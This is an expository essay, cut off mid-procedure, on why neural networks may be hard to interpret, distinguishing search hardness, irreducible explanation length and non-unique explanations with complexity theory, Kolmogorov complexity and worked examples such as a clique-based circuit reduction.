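# Three obstacles to interpreting neural networks: explanations that are hard to find, too long, or not unique

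## What do the three claims say?

Interpretability is the part of AI research that studies how neural networks produce their outputs. A neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple units, called neurons, usually arranged in layers. Each neuron takes numbers from the layer before it, multiplies them by adjustable weights, adds them up and passes on a result. A training procedure sets the weights by adjusting them over many examples until the outputs are good enough. Engineers can therefore read every weight and intermediate value and still not know how the network sorts images or completes sentences. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that it is odd for scientists to know every part of a system exactly and not understand the whole.

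Some people doubt that we will ever be able to interpret neural networks. They usually rely on one of three claims: that finding an explanation takes too much computation, that no short explanation exists, or that several incompatible explanations fit equally well. These claims are easy to confuse because they all seem to lead to the same conclusion. To tell them apart, we have to define what an explanation is and when an investigator would accept one.

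### What researchers accept as an explanation

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look inside a network for the steps of its computation. They typically produce a circuit, a subset of the network's neurons and connections that carries out some behaviour. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) defines an explanation as a circuit, which is where the computation happens, together with an interpretation, which is the algorithm that runs there. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) defines an explanation as any simpler function whose outputs are close to the network's, regardless of what happens inside the network.

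Ayonrinde and Jaburi are stricter. They count an explanation as valid only if it concerns the network itself (and not the software around it), refers to things that exist in the network, traces an unbroken causal chain from input to output, and could turn out to be false. They also distinguish behaviourally faithful explanations, which give the same outputs as the network, from explanatorily faithful ones, which also match its intermediate steps. The sequel to their paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), adds virtues for choosing among valid explanations, chiefly simplicity, fruitfulness and "hard-to-varyness", which is roughly how little of an explanation can be changed without spoiling it.

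*High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a survey of open problems, reports that the field has no consensus on how to judge whether an interpretation is complete, minimal or generalizable.

A toy network from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows how much the choice of explanation depends on the standard used to judge it. The network's input X is either 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, A and B, each copy X. The output is 1 if at least one of them is 1, so it always equals X. To test a circuit, the investigator sets every internal node outside it to 0 and compares the outputs with those of the full network. A alone, B alone, and both together all pass. The empty circuit fails because it outputs 0 even when X is 1. The test therefore doesn't settle whether the output came about through A, B, or both.

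### The specification

The answer depends on the terms of acceptance, which make up the specification. It has four parts:

- the allowed form, for example circuits, decision trees or short programs
- the size bound k, the largest explanation the investigator will accept
- the error tolerance ε, the largest mismatch with the network that still passes
- the set of inputs D on which the explanation has to hold.

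Papers specify these parts differently. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, measure size in neurons. They distinguish local circuits, which must match the network on given inputs, from global circuits, which must match it on all possible inputs. Rao measures size in bits.

A tolerance requires a way of measuring the error. The error can be an average over D or the worst case in D. It can cover only the outputs, or also the effects of interventions, in which the investigator sets an internal value by hand and observes the output. Ayonrinde and Jaburi endorse Dmitry Vaintrob's maxim that one interprets a network only at a given scale of precision, and they add that one must also name the metric for precision. Below, the tolerance includes the choice of metric and interventions, so changing either one changes the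 specification.

For a network N, the acceptable explanations are then the set

Acc(N) = { E in the allowed form : size(E) ≤ k and error(E, N) on D ≤ ε }.

For the toy network, with circuits as the allowed form, both inputs in D and a tolerance of zero, the set looks like this:

| Size bound k | What the test compares | Acceptable circuits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | outputs | none |
| 1 | outputs | {A}, {B} |
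| 2 | outputs | {A}, {B}, {A, B} |
| 1 | outputs, also after setting A or B by hand | none |
| 2 | outputs, also after setting A or B by hand | {A, B} |

The interventions matter because setting A to 1 forces the network's output to 1 whatever the input. The circuit {B} does not contain A, so it still predicts an output equal to X, which is wrong when X is 0. The tolerance matters just as much. If X is 1 in only 1 per cent of cases and the investigator tolerates an average output error of 5 per cent, even the empty circuit, which always predicts 0, passes as an explanation of the network.

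Raising k or ε can only add members to the set. Dropping inputs or interventions from the test has the same effect if the worst case is what counts. (With an average error it need not, since the dropped inputs may be the ones on which the explanation did well.)

### The three claims about the set

Search hardness is the claim that, for a given family of networks, no efficient procedure finds an acceptable explanation (a member of Acc(N)) for every network N in the family that has one. A procedure is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the problem's description. In the search problems that Adolfi and colleagues define, the procedure is given a network, an input and a size bound, and must return a circuit within the bound that reproduces the network's output, or report that none exists.

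Irreducible length is the claim that Acc(N) is empty because k is too small. In Rao's notation, ε_N(k) is the smallest error that any explanation of size at most k achieves, so the claim is that ε_N(k) > ε. It always refers to a particular k. Adolfi and colleagues note that the entire network is a trivial circuit of itself, so a circuit that fits perfectly always exists once k reaches the size of the network. The set can also be empty at every k, but that happens because the allowed form is too limited, not because the explanations are too short. For example, a straight line cannot fit a circle, however long the line's description is.

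People usually have in mind a k that a human reader can manage. Whether explanations of that size exist is an open question. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that humans can understand everything important in the behaviour of such systems, or, in a weaker version, most of it. They call this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism and say that mechanistic interpretability can succeed only if it is true, but they offer no argument that it is.

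Non-uniqueness is the claim that Acc(N) has at least two incompatible members. Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible when they have the same goal and the same way of simplifying, but propose different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. "Through A alone" and "through B alone" are incompatible in this sense. Explanations can also differ without being incompatible, since a description in terms of single neurons and one in terms of whole layers can both be right. Experimenters have found incompatible explanations in small networks, and *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that sufficient groups of neurons need not be unique in pre-trained language models either. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) treats non-uniqueness as the normal case for circuits that match a behaviour.

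### Why irreducible length and non-uniqueness exclude each other

Irreducible length means that no short explanation meets the specification, and non-uniqueness means that at least two do, so a network cannot have both problems under one fixed specification. Someone who argues that a language model is too complicated for any short explanation, and also that a dozen short explanations fit it equally well, has changed the specification partway through. The dozen explanations pass on a few prompts or at a loose tolerance, while the missing one would have to pass on all prompts or at a strict tolerance. Both observations may be correct, but together they do not make a stronger case against any single goal. The same change appears in the table, where the toy network at k = 1 has two rival circuits when only outputs count and none when the test includes interventions.

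*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is consistent with this, although it lists "misspecification" (even the best admissible explanation fits poorly) and "non-identifiability" (several incompatible explanations fit equally well) as separate failures that one task can show together. It describes an interpretability task much as the specification above does, by the questions an explanation has to answer, the admissible explanations, and a measure of error. But its framework ranks explanations by fit and sets no pass mark, so several can tie for best and still fit poorly. With a pass mark, all of them would fail, and the set of passing explanations would be empty.

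Search hardness is also confused with non-uniqueness. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the computational hardness of interpretability questions may leave mechanistic interpretability "underdetermined", meaning that the evidence does not single out one explanation. That inference needs a further premise, because the time a search takes does not by itself determine how many explanations exist.

### P, NP, coNP and the class above them

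The theorems behind search hardness come from computational complexity theory. In this theory, a problem is an infinite collection of questions of the same form. One example is "Does network M have a circuit of at most u neurons that gives M's output on input x?", which gives one question for every choice of M, u and x. The theory sorts problems by how the time needed to answer a question grows with the length of the question's description.

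P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps is bounded by a fixed power of the length of the input. Some interpretability questions can be answered this quickly. For example, an algorithm can find the neurons that respond strongly to every picture in one set and weakly to every picture in another by checking the neurons one at a time. Trying every subset of neurons takes more than polynomial time, because a network of n neurons has 2ⁿ subsets, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ when n = 300.

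NP is the class of problems whose "yes" answers have short evidence that can be checked in polynomial time. The question about M, u and x is in NP because the circuit itself is the evidence, and one can check it by counting its neurons, running it on x and comparing the outputs. A problem is NP-hard if an efficient algorithm for it would yield efficient algorithms for everything in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. Adolfi and colleagues prove that this circuit question is NP-complete. Finding such a circuit is at least as hard, because a fast algorithm for finding one could also be used to answer the question. One would run the algorithm, check whatever it returned, and answer "no" if the check failed or the allotted time ran out.

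All of this assumes that P and NP differ, which would mean that NP-hard problems have no efficient algorithm. Most computer scientists believe that they differ, but nobody has proved it.

A problem is in coNP if every "no" answer has short evidence that can be checked quickly. One example is deciding whether a network's output on x stays the same no matter which k or fewer neurons we remove from a given group. One removal that changes the output is enough to prove the answer is "no", but confirming a "yes" may require checking every possible removal.

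Σ₂ᵖ (read "sigma-two-p") contains both NP and coNP. Its problems have the form "there is a C such that, for every x, a simple test succeeds". The global circuit question has this form: is there a circuit of at most u neurons that matches M on every possible input? Checking a proposed circuit is itself a coNP question, because it means ruling out a mismatch on every input. Adolfi and colleagues prove that the global question is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, meaning it is among the hardest problems in that class.

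### Why no single network is NP-hard to interpret

NP-hardness describes how the difficulty of a problem's worst cases grows with the problem's size, so it applies to families of networks, not to a single network. Once the network, size bound, tolerance and inputs are fixed, the answer is also fixed, whether it is a particular circuit or the word "none". A very short program that only prints this answer would run almost instantly. In complexity theory, that program counts as an efficient solution even if nobody knows which program it is.

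The term "NP-hard" still doesn't apply if the input varies but the network is fixed and takes a fixed number of binary inputs. There are then only finitely many questions, and a table could in principle hold all the answers. The table might be too large to fit in the universe, which is a major practical obstacle but a different one from NP-hardness.

A person who calls a particular language model "NP-hard to interpret" may still mean something sensible, that known methods would take too long on that model. A theorem about all networks of a given type can make this empirical claim more plausible but cannot establish it, because the theorem guarantees only that some cases of that type are hard.

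### Kolmogorov complexity

Defining irreducible length requires a measure of length that does not depend on a clumsy choice of notation, and the standard candidate is Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity of a function g, written K(g), is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes g correctly on every input. Rao counts g as simple enough to serve as an explanation if K(g) ≤ k.

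The definition does depend on the programming language, or strictly on the universal machine that runs the program, but only up to a constant. Suppose the shortest program for g in one language is 5,000 bits long. In another language one can put an interpreter for the first language in front of those 5,000 bits, and the result computes g. The interpreter has the same length whatever g is. So for any two languages there is a constant c such that

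|K₁(g) − K₂(g)| ≤ c for every function g.

The constant is additive, so it hardly matters for very complex functions, but it can matter a great deal for explanations short enough to read. If the interpreter takes up 10,000 bits, "no explanation is under 8,000 bits" may be true in one language and false in the other. One could even design a language in which a single symbol stands for the network in question. A claim that explanations of one network cannot be shorter than some number of bits is therefore definite only if it specifies the language.

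No algorithm computes K(g) for every g. Finding a program for g proves that K(g) is at most that program's length, but there is no general method for proving that no shorter program exists. A shorter description is also not necessarily clearer. Ayonrinde and Jaburi remark that a compressed zip file does not obviously give more understanding than the original.

### Identifiability

The vocabulary for non-uniqueness comes from statistics. A statistical model is a family of probability distributions, one for each value of an unknown parameter θ. The model is identifiable if different values of θ always give different distributions of the data. Suppose a scale shows only the combined weight of two parcels. A reading of 5 kilograms could mean the parcels weigh 2 and 3 kilograms, or 1 and 4. Repeating the measurement won't help determine the individual weights, but weighing one parcel separately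 would.

Méloux and colleagues apply the idea to interpretability, calling an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that meets the criteria in use. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* requires a single best-fitting explanation, apart from harmless differences such as a rotation of the coordinates. The meaning shifts slightly, since the statistical definition covers every value of θ in the model, whereas the interpretability versions concern one network and one set of criteria. In both cases, more data of the same kind cannot distinguish candidates that agree on all such data, but a new kind of question sometimes can. The separate weighing does this for the parcels, and the interventions on A and B do it for the toy network.

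The identifiability problem can arise even if a network has a true mechanism. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that each network contains a unique idealised explanation of its own behaviour. Even if they are right, an investigator needs criteria that rule out other candidate explanations in order to recover it.

### Three senses of "unsolvable"

A problem can be unsolvable because no answer exists. For example, no whole number has 2 as its square, and no circuit of size 0 reproduces the toy network exactly. Irreducible length makes interpretability unsolvable in this sense for the given k and ε.

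Search hardness means that an answer exists but finding it would take too much computation to be feasible. An encrypted file, for example, has a key, but trying every possible key would take longer than the sun will last. For a finite network and a finite list of test inputs, an exhaustive search for circuits always ends eventually, so the obstacle is time.

The word can also mean that the question does not determine a single answer. For example, "the number whose square is 4" could be 2 or −2. When explanations are not unique, an investigator likewise has several answers, and the question gives no reason to prefer one.

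Much of what holds interpretability back today is not unsolvable in any of these senses. Adolfi and colleagues describe current circuit search as heavy manual work over large spaces, and more staff could do more of it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes a class of errors that come from small samples, arbitrary random seeds and not correcting for testing many hypotheses. Ordinary statistical practice addresses all of these. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call interpretability a "socio-technical problem" and want social scientists and specialists in human-computer interaction to work on it, which is a matter of hiring and organisation.

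More resources help much less with the three obstacles themselves. In an exhaustive search over circuits, each additional neuron doubles the number of candidates, so a thousand times more compute lets the search cover only about ten more neurons. Better algorithms can be much faster on many networks, but if P and NP differ, none is efficient on all of them. More measurements of the same kind will not distinguish explanations that agree on every such measurement. Resources help with irreducible length only by raising the size bound k. A large team with good software can work with a longer explanation than one reader can, so an explanation that was too long under the old bound may be acceptable under the new one.

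## Can each claim be true without the others?

Four small functions show that each claim can hold while the other two fail, and that all three can fail together. Their inputs and outputs consist of 0s and 1s. A large enough neural network can compute any such function, so each of the four could be the behaviour of a network. In every case the tolerance is zero, and the test compares outputs only, on all possible inputs. The other parts of the specification are as follows:

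| Function | Allowed form | Size bound k | Claim that holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A table that a generator produces from a secret seed | the generator's code followed by a 128-bit seed | 10,128 bits | search hardness |
| A table of coin flips | any program in one fixed language | 1,000,000 bits | irreducible length |
| XOR of two inputs | formulas with two intermediate gates and an output gate | 3 gates | non-uniqueness |
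| A copy of one of 20 inputs | "the output equals input number i" | 5 bits | none |

### A table grown from a secret seed

A generator is a deterministic program that stretches a short string, the seed, into a longer one. Suppose someone flips a coin 128 times, uses the results as the seed, and gets 1,048,576 bits out. These bits can serve as the outputs of a function with 20 input bits, one for each of the 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible inputs. A network stores this table of outputs in its weights and nothing else of interest. The investigator can read the whole table and the generator's code, but does not know the seed.

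If the code takes up 10,000 bits, code and seed together reproduce the table from 10,128 bits, which is less than 1 per cent of its length. A short explanation therefore exists. It is also almost surely the only one of the allowed form. If the generator's tables coincide no more often than independent coin flips would, two given seeds produce the same table with probability 2^−1,048,576. There are fewer than 2²⁵⁵ pairs of seeds, so the chance that any pair coincides is below 2^−1,048,321. (This does depend on the generator. One that ignored the last bit of its seed would give every table at least two seeds.)

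Finding the seed by trying every candidate is infeasible. There are 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, candidates, so a billion machines that each tested a trillion seeds per second would need about 11 billion years.

A more efficient method might not need to try them all. Whether one exists depends on whether the generator is pseudorandom, meaning that no efficient procedure can distinguish its outputs from coin flips. Goldreich (2008), in *Pseudorandom Generators*, compares this to guessing how a coin will land while it is in the air. The coin's motion already determines the result, but an observer who cannot process the measurements fast enough guesses right only half the time.

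In the formal definition, the seed length n can grow. Let s be a random seed of n bits and r a random string as long as the generator's output G(s). G must run in polynomial time and produce more bits than it receives. It is pseudorandom if, for every efficient test T (which may itself flip coins) and every positive polynomial p,

| Pr[T(G(s)) = 1] − Pr[T(r) = 1] | < 1/p(n) for all sufficiently large n.

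In the example, the output could have n³/2 bits, which is 1,048,576 when n = 128.

An efficient method for finding seeds would break this condition. To test a string, one could run the method on it, feed the resulting seed into the generator, and output 1 if the same string came out. Every table from the generator would pass. A string of 1,048,576 coin flips would pass only if it matched one of the generator's tables. There are at most 2¹²⁸ of these, so the probability is at most 2^−1,048,448. Even a method that worked for only one seed in a hundred would break the condition, because a gap of 0.01 exceeds 1/p(n) once n is large. Pseudorandomness therefore makes the search hard for almost all seeds, whereas NP-hardness guarantees only that some cases are hard.

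Nobody has proved that pseudorandom generators exist. Goldreich shows that they exist if and only if one-way functions do. These are functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert on typical outputs. If one-way functions exist, then P and NP differ, but nobody knows whether the reverse holds, so this example needs a stronger assumption than the NP-hardness results do. Experiments cannot settle the matter either, because, as Goldreich warns, a generator that passes some statistical tests may fail the next one.

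The assumption is closely tied to the search for short descriptions. In *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity*, Liu and Pass (2020) study time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string within a set time limit. They prove that one-way functions exist if and only if every efficient algorithm gets this length wrong on a small but non-negligible share of strings.

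*On one-way functions and the average time complexity of almost-optimal compression* (Zimand, 2024) proves a similar equivalence for finding a nearly shortest program, however long that program takes to run. One-way functions exist if and only if some efficient process generates strings that every efficient compressor often fails to compress almost optimally. In the proof, the strings come from a generator half the time and from coin flips the other half. A good compressor would shrink the generator's strings and leave most of the others at nearly full length, so it could be used to tell the two apart. So allowing other forms of program would not help the investigator in the example, at least as seeds and tables grow.

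### A table of coin flips

Suppose someone fills the table's 1,048,576 rows by flipping a coin for each one. Almost every table made this way has no description much shorter than itself, because there are far fewer short descriptions than possible tables.

Let N be the number of bits in the table, so that there are 2^N possible tables. The number of programs shorter than N − c bits is

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(N−c−1) = 2^(N−c) − 1.

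There are fewer than 2^(N−c) programs shorter than N−c bits, and each produces at most one table. So fewer than one in 2^c of the 2^N tables can be shortened by more than c bits. For example, there are eight 3-bit strings but only seven programs shorter than 3 bits, so at least one of the strings has no shorter program.

Zimand derives a slightly sharper bound for prefix-free programs, where no program is the beginning of another. Fewer than one table in 2^c can then be shortened by c bits or more.

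Fewer than one table in a thousand can be shortened by more than 10 bits, and fewer than one in a million by more than 20. Meeting the size bound of 1,000,000 bits requires a saving of less than 5 per cent. By Rao's version of the count, at most 2^1,000,001 − 1 functions have a program within that bound, so the probability that a table of coin flips has one is below 2^−48,575. The argument requires no assumption about P and NP, and it applies however clever or fast the investigator is. It does not prove that any particular table lacks such a program, since coin flips could in principle produce all zeros.

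Tables that have no program within the bound have no acceptable explanation, so there are no competing explanations to choose between and none for a search to miss. If the investigator raises k enough to allow a program that prints the full table, that program is easy to find by running the network on each of the 1,048,576 inputs and recording the outputs.

This counts as efficient because the number of runs is roughly proportional to the size of the network's description. A network that computes such a table cannot be small, because its weights and a short program for running it also describe the table, so the counting bound applies to them too.

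Rao calls random functions "inherently unexplainable", meaning that any much simpler function must differ from them substantially. This is true if the tolerance is strict and the size bound is well below the length of the table. With a very loose tolerance, even the constant function 0 would count as an explanation, since it matches about half of the rows.

### Two formulas for XOR

XOR, short for "exclusive or", is the function that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. One formula for it is "A or B, but not both". It uses one gate to check whether either input is 1, another to check whether both are, and a third to combine the results. A second formula is "A without B, or B without A", which uses one gate for each case and a third to combine them. Both formulas have three gates, not counting negations.

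| A | B | either | both | either, but not both | only A | only B | only A, or only B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two output columns are identical. More data cannot separate the formulas, because these four rows are all the inputs there are. But the formulas make different predictions about what happens when someone fixes the value of an intermediate gate:

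| Gate | Outputs on 00, 01, 10, 11 with the gate fixed at 0 | Outputs with the gate fixed at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| either | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 0 |
| both | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| only A | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| only B | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |

The two rows for the first formula share no pattern with the two rows for the second. Suppose a network computes XOR with two internal units, and an investigator wants to know which pair of gates the units implement. Both formulas pass the output-only test, although they describe different algorithms. If the test also included fixing the units at 0 or 1, at most one formula could pass.

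The two formulas are neither too long nor hard to find. Both fit within three gates, and a computer can find them by brute force. Each intermediate gate joins A and B with "and" or "or", and either input may be negated, so there are eight possibilities for each gate. The output gate also has eight, which makes 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 formulas of this shape. Sixteen of them compute XOR, and all sixteen are versions of the two above with the gates in a different order or the negations in different places. Allowing larger formulas gives more ways to compute XOR. Méloux and colleagues, who also look for such formulas inside trained networks, count 56 ways to write XOR with "and", "or" and "not" in formulas up to three levels deep.

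### A copy of one input

The last function has 20 input bits and outputs one of them unchanged, say the seventh. The investigator knows that the function copies one of its input bits but not which one. Five bits are enough to identify it, because they can distinguish 32 possibilities.

To find which input the network copies, the investigator sets all 20 inputs to 0, runs the network, and then flips one input at a time. Only flipping the seventh changes the output. This takes 21 runs, and a network with a thousand inputs would need 1,001. The answer is also unique, since "the output equals input 7" and "the output equals input 8" disagree on half of all input combinations.

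This result depends on the specification. If the investigator did not know that the function copies one input, they could not be certain from 21 runs what it does on any of the other 1,048,555 settings. If inputs 7 and 8 were always equal in the set of inputs D, "it copies input 7" and "it copies input 8" would both fit. The result also depends on the allowed form of explanation. Here an explanation only has to name the input, whereas a circuit would also have to specify which internal nodes carry the bit, as in the toy network with nodes A and B.

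### Does a unique solution make the search easier?

In the example with the secret seed, the explanation is unique but still hard to find. That example relies on one-way functions, but a more general result concerns satisfiability, a standard NP-complete problem. The problem is to decide whether a formula has a solution, which is an assignment of true or false to each variable that makes the whole formula true. A formula with 100 variables may have no solutions, exactly one, or as many as 2¹⁰⁰.

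Valiant and Vazirani (1986), in *NP is as easy as detecting unique solutions*, prove that finding the solution of a formula guaranteed to have exactly one is as hard as satisfiability in general, under randomised reductions. The wide variation is therefore not what makes the problem hard. A randomised reduction is an efficient procedure that uses coin flips to turn one problem into another and succeeds with a reasonable probability.

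The reduction adds random conditions to a formula, such as "an even number of these variables are true". Each condition removes about half of the remaining solutions, so a formula with 1,000 solutions has about one left after ten conditions. Since the number of solutions is unknown, the reduction makes one version of the formula with no added conditions, one with a single condition, and so on, up to one with as many conditions as there are variables.

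If the original formula has any solution, there is at least a 1/4 chance that one of these versions has exactly one solution. Repeating the procedure 20 times reduces the chance of failure to about 0.3 per cent. Any solution to one of the versions also solves the original formula. An efficient algorithm for formulas with a single solution would therefore give an efficient randomised algorithm for satisfiability in general, and so for every problem in NP.

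Finding out whether a solution is unique is also hard. Valiant and Vazirani show that, again under randomised reductions, deciding whether a formula has exactly one solution is at least as hard as any problem in Dᵖ, a class that contains both NP and coNP.

The theorem is about formulas, and applying it to neural network circuits would require a translation that preserves the number of solutions. But it undermines the hope that criteria strict enough to leave only one candidate explanation would by themselves make that explanation easy to find.

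Having many solutions can even make a search easier, if they are a large enough share of the candidates. If the generator in the first example ignored 100 of the 128 bits in its seed, at least 2¹⁰⁰ seeds would produce each table. Guessing seeds at random would then take about 2²⁸ (268 million) attempts on average, which an ordinary computer can manage.

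## How hard is it to find a short explanation?

Someone who stores a table grown from a secret seed in a network hides the table's short explanation on purpose. Adolfi and colleagues study how hard it is to find the circuits that interpretability researchers actually look for. They consider multi-layer perceptrons, a simple kind of network in which each neuron adds a constant, called the bias, to its weighted sum and passes on the result, or 0 if the result is negative. In their proofs, the output neuron gives 1 if its sum is above 0, and 0 otherwise. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, contain multi-layer perceptrons, so the results are also relevant to finding circuits made of individual neurons in those models.

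### Sufficient, minimal, necessary and patched circuits

A sufficient circuit is a set of neurons that still gives the network's output after the investigator deletes all the others. It is minimal if no smaller part of it is also sufficient. It is minimum if no sufficient circuit anywhere in the network has fewer neurons. Every minimum circuit is minimal, but a minimal circuit can be larger than the minimum.

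A necessary circuit is a set of neurons that shares at least one neuron with every sufficient circuit. Deleting it always breaks the behaviour, however redundant the network is, because the remaining neurons contain no sufficient circuit.

To test for a patched circuit, an investigator runs the network on an input y, records the neurons' values, and copies some of them into runs on other inputs. The copied neurons form a patched circuit if the network then produces the same output as it did for y on each of those other inputs. Some researchers prefer patching to deletion because replacing a neuron's value with 0 is arbitrary and may misrepresent what the neuron does inside the full network.

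Each definition leads to a yes-or-no question with a size bound u:

| Circuit | Question | On given inputs | On all possible inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | Can u or fewer neurons reproduce the output on their own? | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Minimal sufficient | Can u or fewer neurons do so with none to spare? | NP-complete | NP-hard, in Σ₂ᵖ |
| Necessary | Can u or fewer neurons include a member of every sufficient circuit? | NP-hard, in Σ₂ᵖ | NP-hard, in Σ₂ᵖ |
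| Patched | Can copying the values of u or fewer neurons carry the output over? | NP-complete | NP-hard, in Σ₂ᵖ |

If P and NP differ, no efficient algorithm answers any of these questions for every network. The difference between NP and Σ₂ᵖ still matters in practice. An NP-complete question can be translated efficiently into satisfiability, and existing programs solve many large satisfiability problems. The global question about sufficient circuits has no such efficient translation unless NP and Σ₂ᵖ are the same class. Adolfi and colleagues think this gap partly explains "interpretability illusions", in which a circuit matches the network on a test set but fails on other inputs.

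Counting sufficient circuits is harder still. An investigator might want the count to judge how likely a rough search is to find one, or how many rival explanations there are. An NP problem is to decide whether a solution exists, and the corresponding problem of counting the solutions belongs to the class #P (read "sharp P"). Counting the sufficient circuits for a given input is #P-complete, with or without a size limit and whether the count includes all such circuits or only minimal ones. For circuits that must match on all inputs, the proofs show that counting is #P-hard. An efficient method for either count would also give efficient solutions to every problem in NP, coNP and Σ₂ᵖ.

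### A clique hidden in 12 neurons

The proof that finding a sufficient circuit is NP-hard starts from a problem about graphs, which are sets of points with lines between some of them. A clique is a group of points in which a line joins every pair. Deciding whether a graph contains a clique of k points is NP-complete. Adolfi and colleagues turn any graph into a network that has a small circuit exactly when the graph has a clique of k points.

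Take a graph with five points, a to e, and five lines, ab, ac, bc, cd and de. The question is whether it contains a clique of three points. The corresponding network has 12 neurons in four layers, and all the connections below have weight 1:

- one input neuron
- five point neurons, which pass the input on
- five line neurons, each connected to the neurons of its two end points, with a bias of −1
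- one output neuron, connected to all the line neurons, with a bias of −2.

A line neuron outputs 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 if both its end points are active and 1 − 1 = 0 if only one is. The output neuron is active only if at least three line neurons are, since two give 2 − 2 = 0. (For a clique of k points, the bias is −(k(k−1)/2 − 1), so the output neuron needs at least as many active line neurons as the clique has lines.) On input 1, every neuron in the full network is active, so the output neuron's sum is 5 − 2 = 3 and the network outputs 1.

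A sufficient circuit of at most 8 neurons must contain the input neuron, the output neuron and at least three line neurons. That leaves room for at most three point neurons, which must include both ends of each line. Three lines among three points form a triangle, which is a clique of three. The graph has a triangle, so the circuit exists. It consists of the neurons for a, b, c, ab, ac and bc, plus the input and output. If the graph had no triangle, the smallest sufficient circuit would have at least 9 neurons.

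The same construction works for every graph and every k, and a computer can carry it out quickly. So a fast algorithm for finding small circuits would also give us a fast algorithm for finding cliques, and therefore for solving every problem in NP.

With 12 neurons the search is easy, because there are only 2¹² = 4,096 subsets to try. A 300-neuron network has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ subsets, and a computer that tested a billion per second would need about 6 × 10⁷³ years to try them all.

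The small network also shows how the kinds of circuit differ. Any three of the five lines, together with their end points, make a minimal circuit, so there are ten minimal circuits. One has 8 neurons, five have 9 and four have 10. Only two lines, ab and de, avoid c, so all ten circuits include the neuron for c. That neuron is therefore a necessary circuit by itself.

The network just copies its input, outputting 0 on input 0 and 1 on input 1. An investigator who accepts any short program as an explanation can find "the output equals the input" by running the network twice. The search is hard only if the investigator has to identify the neurons that produce this behavior, using as few neurons as possible. The NP-hardness of finding circuits therefore doesn't imply that other forms of explanation are hard to find for the same networks.

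### Shallow networks and small circuits

The problem is NP-hard even for networks with only four layers, one input neuron, one output neuron and no weight above 1, because every network in the clique construction meets these limits. The difficulty therefore does not depend on having many layers.

A small circuit might still be easy to find in a large network. Parameterised complexity, a branch of complexity theory, studies this kind of hope by treating some feature of the problem as a small number k. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if an algorithm solves it in time

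f(k) · nᶜ,

where n is the length of the input, c is a constant that does not depend on k, and f can grow as fast as it likes. The exponential cost then depends only on k. For example, it takes roughly 2ᵏ times the size of the graph to find k points that together touch every line. Researchers believe that finding a clique of k points has no algorithm of this kind. Problems at least as hard as the clique problem in this sense are called W[1]-hard.

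Adolfi and colleagues prove that finding a sufficient circuit is W[1]-hard even if k covers the network's depth, its largest weight and bias, its numbers of inputs and outputs, and the size, depth and width of the circuit itself. For a circuit of 10 neurons, a network of 300 neurons has about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ candidate subsets, and a network of 3,000 has about 1.6 × 10²⁸. Brute force therefore takes about ten billion times as long on the larger network. A fixed-parameter algorithm with c = 2 would take only a hundred times as long, but none exists for this problem if the standard conjecture about W[1] is true.

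Limiting both depth and width makes the problem fixed-parameter tractable, but only because this limits the total number of neurons, which makes it feasible to try every subset.

Depth can matter for other questions, such as how few input features one has to change to flip a network's output. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) shows that this question is strictly easier for networks of 6 layers than for networks of 36, provided the weights have few digits and the levels of a related parameterised hierarchy really differ.

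### Settling for almost the smallest circuit

An investigator might accept a circuit slightly larger than the minimum. For sufficient circuits, Adolfi and colleagues rule out several guarantees of getting close, under standard assumptions. No efficient algorithm always comes within a fixed number of neurons of the minimum, however large that number is. Nor can an investigator get as close as they like in percentage terms, say within 10 per cent and then 1 per cent, by accepting longer but still polynomial running times. The problem also remains hard for randomized algorithms and for algorithms allowed to fail on a small number of inputs.

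These results leave open whether an efficient algorithm can always find a sufficient circuit at most twice the minimum size. If P and NP differ, no efficient algorithm can do this for necessary circuits, whether the limit is twice the minimum or any other fixed multiple. The proof constructs a network from an instance of the hitting set problem, which asks for the smallest group of elements that includes at least one member of every set in a list. The smallest necessary circuit in this network has as many neurons as the smallest hitting set has elements, so an algorithm that approximates one would approximate the other equally well.

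The same three researchers had already argued in *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering* (2024) that answering basic questions about circuits is infeasible, even approximately. They were responding to a common belief in the cognitive sciences that artificial networks offer a shortcut to theories of the mind because researchers can observe and alter every part of a network.

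### Quasi-minimal circuits

Adolfi and colleagues also look for weaker requirements that an efficient algorithm can meet. In a minimal circuit, deleting any neuron changes the output. A quasi-minimal circuit needs only one neuron whose deletion changes the output, called the breaking point, and may contain any number of neurons that contribute nothing.

An efficient algorithm finds a quasi-minimal circuit for a given input x as follows:

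1. Put the neurons in some order for deletion.
2. Mark the full network "works" and the empty network "fails".
3. Go to the point halfway between the two marks, delete every neuron up to that point in the order, and run what is left on x.
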